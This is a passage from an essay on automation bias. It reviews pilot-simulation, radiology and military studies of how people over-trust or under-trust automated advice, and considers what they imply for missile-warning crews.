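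On average, these students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. A survey of their opinions would have made them look sceptical, yet they followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared people working alone with people working together, a comparison the crisis simulations lacked. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped to watch the display while doing multiplication problems. Having a co-pilot did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The margin of error was about three-quarters of a mistake out of six, so a modest benefit is possible, but a second person did not solve the problem. Adding the word "Verify"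 to each instruction did not significantly reduce errors either.

Students who had learned about automation bias and how it leads to errors obeyed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, 43 per cent compared with 64 per cent after ordinary training. Telling students only that they must verify the aid's instructions lowered the figure to 55 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

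Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights in which professional pilots used to computerised cockpits could make the same two kinds of error. Skitka reports that automation bias also remained a problem in two-person crews. Professional training therefore does not make people immune to it. But the pilots flew different scenarios from the students, so their errors do not show which group was more susceptible. The earlier finding that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones is a reason not to assume that professionals do better.

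### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Medicine offers a clearer test of experience, because researchers can show the same images to doctors at different career stages. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

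The table shows the results as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. The review calls them the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
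| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the software's suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists misrated 80 per cent of the mammograms. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still misrated 55 per cent. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups performed almost identically, so a hospital that checked its staff only on such cases could not tell who would be misled when the software was wrong.

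The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later mammograms (70 per cent). At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62 per cent of these 40 correctly, and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent. The inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion. They accepted too much bad advice but also rejected some good advice, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have been enough.

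These figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so some of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than incorrect ones misleading them.

A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), did test people with and without AI. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. They saw each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

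The three inexperienced radiologists gave 30 ratings of these false findings. Without the program, they were certain in 19 of the 30 that there was no aneurysm, but with it they were certain in only seven. The number of unnecessary MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. Among the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number of ratings that confidently ruled out an aneurysm fell from 18 to 14, which was not a significant change. Among the three very experienced radiologists, the number stayed at 19.

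The same program also helped the inexperienced radiologists most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 per cent. The very experienced group had already found 94 per cent unaided. Reading times fell by 19 to 28 per cent in all three groups, and the specialists did not accept more false findings.

Kim and colleagues' specialists resisted the machine's errors much better than Dratsch and colleagues' did, which may be because the tasks differed. A specialist can inspect the exact spot marked on an artery, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a judgement of degree and harder to prove wrong. Kim and colleagues also had only three very experienced radiologists, who could have been unusually resistant by chance.

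### When the machine misses something

Kim and colleagues' participants worried little about the program missing aneurysms, because many assumed that its makers had designed it to catch nearly everything. That assumption can be dangerous. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which AI wrongly cleared mammograms that showed cancer. The median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their eye movements showed that they also looked at the images less closely.

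A false all-clear can be harder for an expert to correct than a false alarm, because it gives her a reason not to look. After an alarm, she knows where to look and may discover that nothing is there.

Experts may also follow AI advice they doubt. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to order further tests on anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's view that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but for these two radiologists accountability was a reason to follow the AI.

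*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* offers some evidence that people can act against their own judgement in this way. Trainee radiologists assessed breast images after seeing AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that they classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate. An officer could likewise judge a signal to be harmless but report a possible attack because the software had flagged one. The West Point cadets' aircraft task would not reveal this, because it recorded how they identified an aircraft but not what they would do about it.

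These medical studies show that skill at a specific task can reduce automation bias among professionals. They don't show how far professionals differ from the public, because even the least experienced participants were doctors.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Two well-known military failures seem to support opposite conclusions about whether trained crews trust machines too much. In one, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking warplane. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion because the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner.

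During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for an incoming missile, and its crews were used to relying on the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers this kind of harm, including injuries to bystanders as well as users.

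Both crews were trained and believed they were under attack, but they may have differed in what they had to go on besides the machine's output. The crew of the *Vincennes* were already in a battle and expected an air attack, so they could interpret the radar contact to fit that expectation. The Patriot crews had little independent information about the aircraft and only moments to decide. People who already expect an attack may see one, and those with little other information may have no basis for questioning the machine's output.

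Neither case shows how often such crews make these errors. Investigators study accidents, so there is little record of the many occasions on which crews rightly followed or overruled a system. A defence ministry therefore cannot estimate from two disasters whether its operators are too trusting or too sceptical. It can conclude that military training does not rule out either mistake, and that both can lead a crew to fire on the wrong target.

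### The dispute over target approvals in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza seems to provide a much larger record of soldiers working with AI recommendations, but the accounts conflict. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, a system that searches data for suspected combatants. According to the passage, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and reports suggested that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

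At about 20 seconds per target, one person could review 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes per target, the review would take about three years. If the reports are right, operators could hardly have checked the intelligence behind each name for themselves.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders would accept. On this account, the important decisions came earlier and higher up, when commanders decided how sure the army had to be before it treated someone as a target.

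Settling the dispute would require records of individual reviews, including how long each lasted, what other evidence the operator consulted and whether the target proved genuine. Review times alone would not be enough, because twenty seconds might be reasonable for a final signature after other analysts had spent hours on a case, and a long review could be a formality.

The commanders' role also makes it hard to blame a bad outcome on operators' automation bias. Suppose operators approve 60 per cent of the mistaken names they see. The invented figures below show what happens if a commander accepts a lower level of confidence.

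| Commander's threshold | Mistaken names per 1,000 | Mistaken names approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 30 |
| Loose | 200 | 120 |

The operators are no more trusting in the second case, but they approve four times as many mistaken targets. Even if they noticed the decline in quality and approved only 40 per cent of the mistakes, they would still approve 80. An experiment would then show that the operators had become more resistant to bad advice, even though wrongful strikes had increased.

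### How aversion and deference can both be real

In the Israeli targeting experiments, soldiers preferred human analysts to AI, while reports described operators approving AI targets almost automatically. Both can be true, because the experiments compared responses to human and AI advice, whereas the reports described only how readily operators approved AI targets. Suppose soldiers approve 90 per cent of the targets that analysts suggest and 80 per cent of those that an AI suggests. An experimenter would correctly find aversion to AI, and a journalist who saw only the 80 per cent figure would correctly describe deference. Neither would know whether the soldiers had approved the right targets.

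Workload could widen the apparent contradiction between scepticism about automated advice and compliance with it. A soldier in an experiment can give one case her full attention, but an operator with a queue of targets must divide it among them. The same people can be both sceptical and compliant. The students in Skitka's experiment underrated the automated aid, yet followed most of its wrong instructions while they were busy with the joystick.

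By contrast, the Australian trainee officers studied by Dobos and colleagues had no other task to distract them, and they hardly reacted to the AI labels in their film clips. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will take some notice of it. The trainees may have found it more natural to trust their eyes, which they had relied on all their lives, than unfamiliar software.

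Such labels should be more useful to people who cannot see the object clearly, and some of the trainees watched blurrier footage. For an average clip in the rifle-and-camera set, the published coefficients imply that these trainees were right 50 per cent of the time with correct labels, 57 per cent with incorrect labels and 33 per cent with none. The labels had no statistically significant effect here either, and there is no sign in these figures that trainees followed them. If the labels helped at all, they may have done so by drawing attention to the object, whether or not they identified it correctly. Testing this would require more trainees, and testing the role of workload would require giving them a second task.

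Orders can override both scepticism and indifference, because an operator who privately doubts a system will still follow it if procedure requires her to. Researchers who test soldiers one at a time remove this pressure, along with the pressure from a commander who expects a certain number of targets by morning.

Repeated use also matters, and most experiments are too short for participants to form habits. An operator might behave like the participants in the Israeli experiments in her first week, but more like the operators in the press reports by her sixth month. No study described here followed the same soldiers long enough to test this.

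### Which lessons apply to a missile-warning centre

A warning crew works under several of the conditions that led people to make errors in these studies. Its systems must be right almost all the time to be usable, and people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids. The crew has three minutes to assess an alarm. Several people share the work, but the pairs in Skitka's study missed about as much as students working alone.

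Real attacks are also far rarer than the diseases radiologists look for. Kim and colleagues note that about 2 per cent of people have a cerebral aneurysm, so even an accurate program will produce more false findings than true ones in everyday use. Radiologists still see real aneurysms, but American warning crews have so far received only false "attack" warnings and correct all-clears.

Long service could therefore teach an officer to doubt the system when it reports an attack but trust it when it reports nothing. She might show algorithm aversion in the first case and automation bias in the second, and averaging the two would make her look well calibrated. Training may correct only one of these tendencies. After Skitka's students learned about automation bias, they obeyed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid had failed to report.

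Warning centres differ most from the other workplaces in how much feedback their staff get. A pilot who relies on a faulty instrument will often find out before landing. Radiologists can compare their readings with biopsies and later scans, and they see thousands of cases over a career. Warning crews can check how well they and their software identify test launches and space rockets, but not how well they would recognise a surprise attack. Exercises can partly make up for this, although their designers have to guess what a real attack would look like and how the software would fail.

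The very experienced radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study could dismiss the program's errors because they had seen so many real arteries. No officer has comparable experience of nuclear attacks, so years of service may help officers less in dismissing a program's errors.
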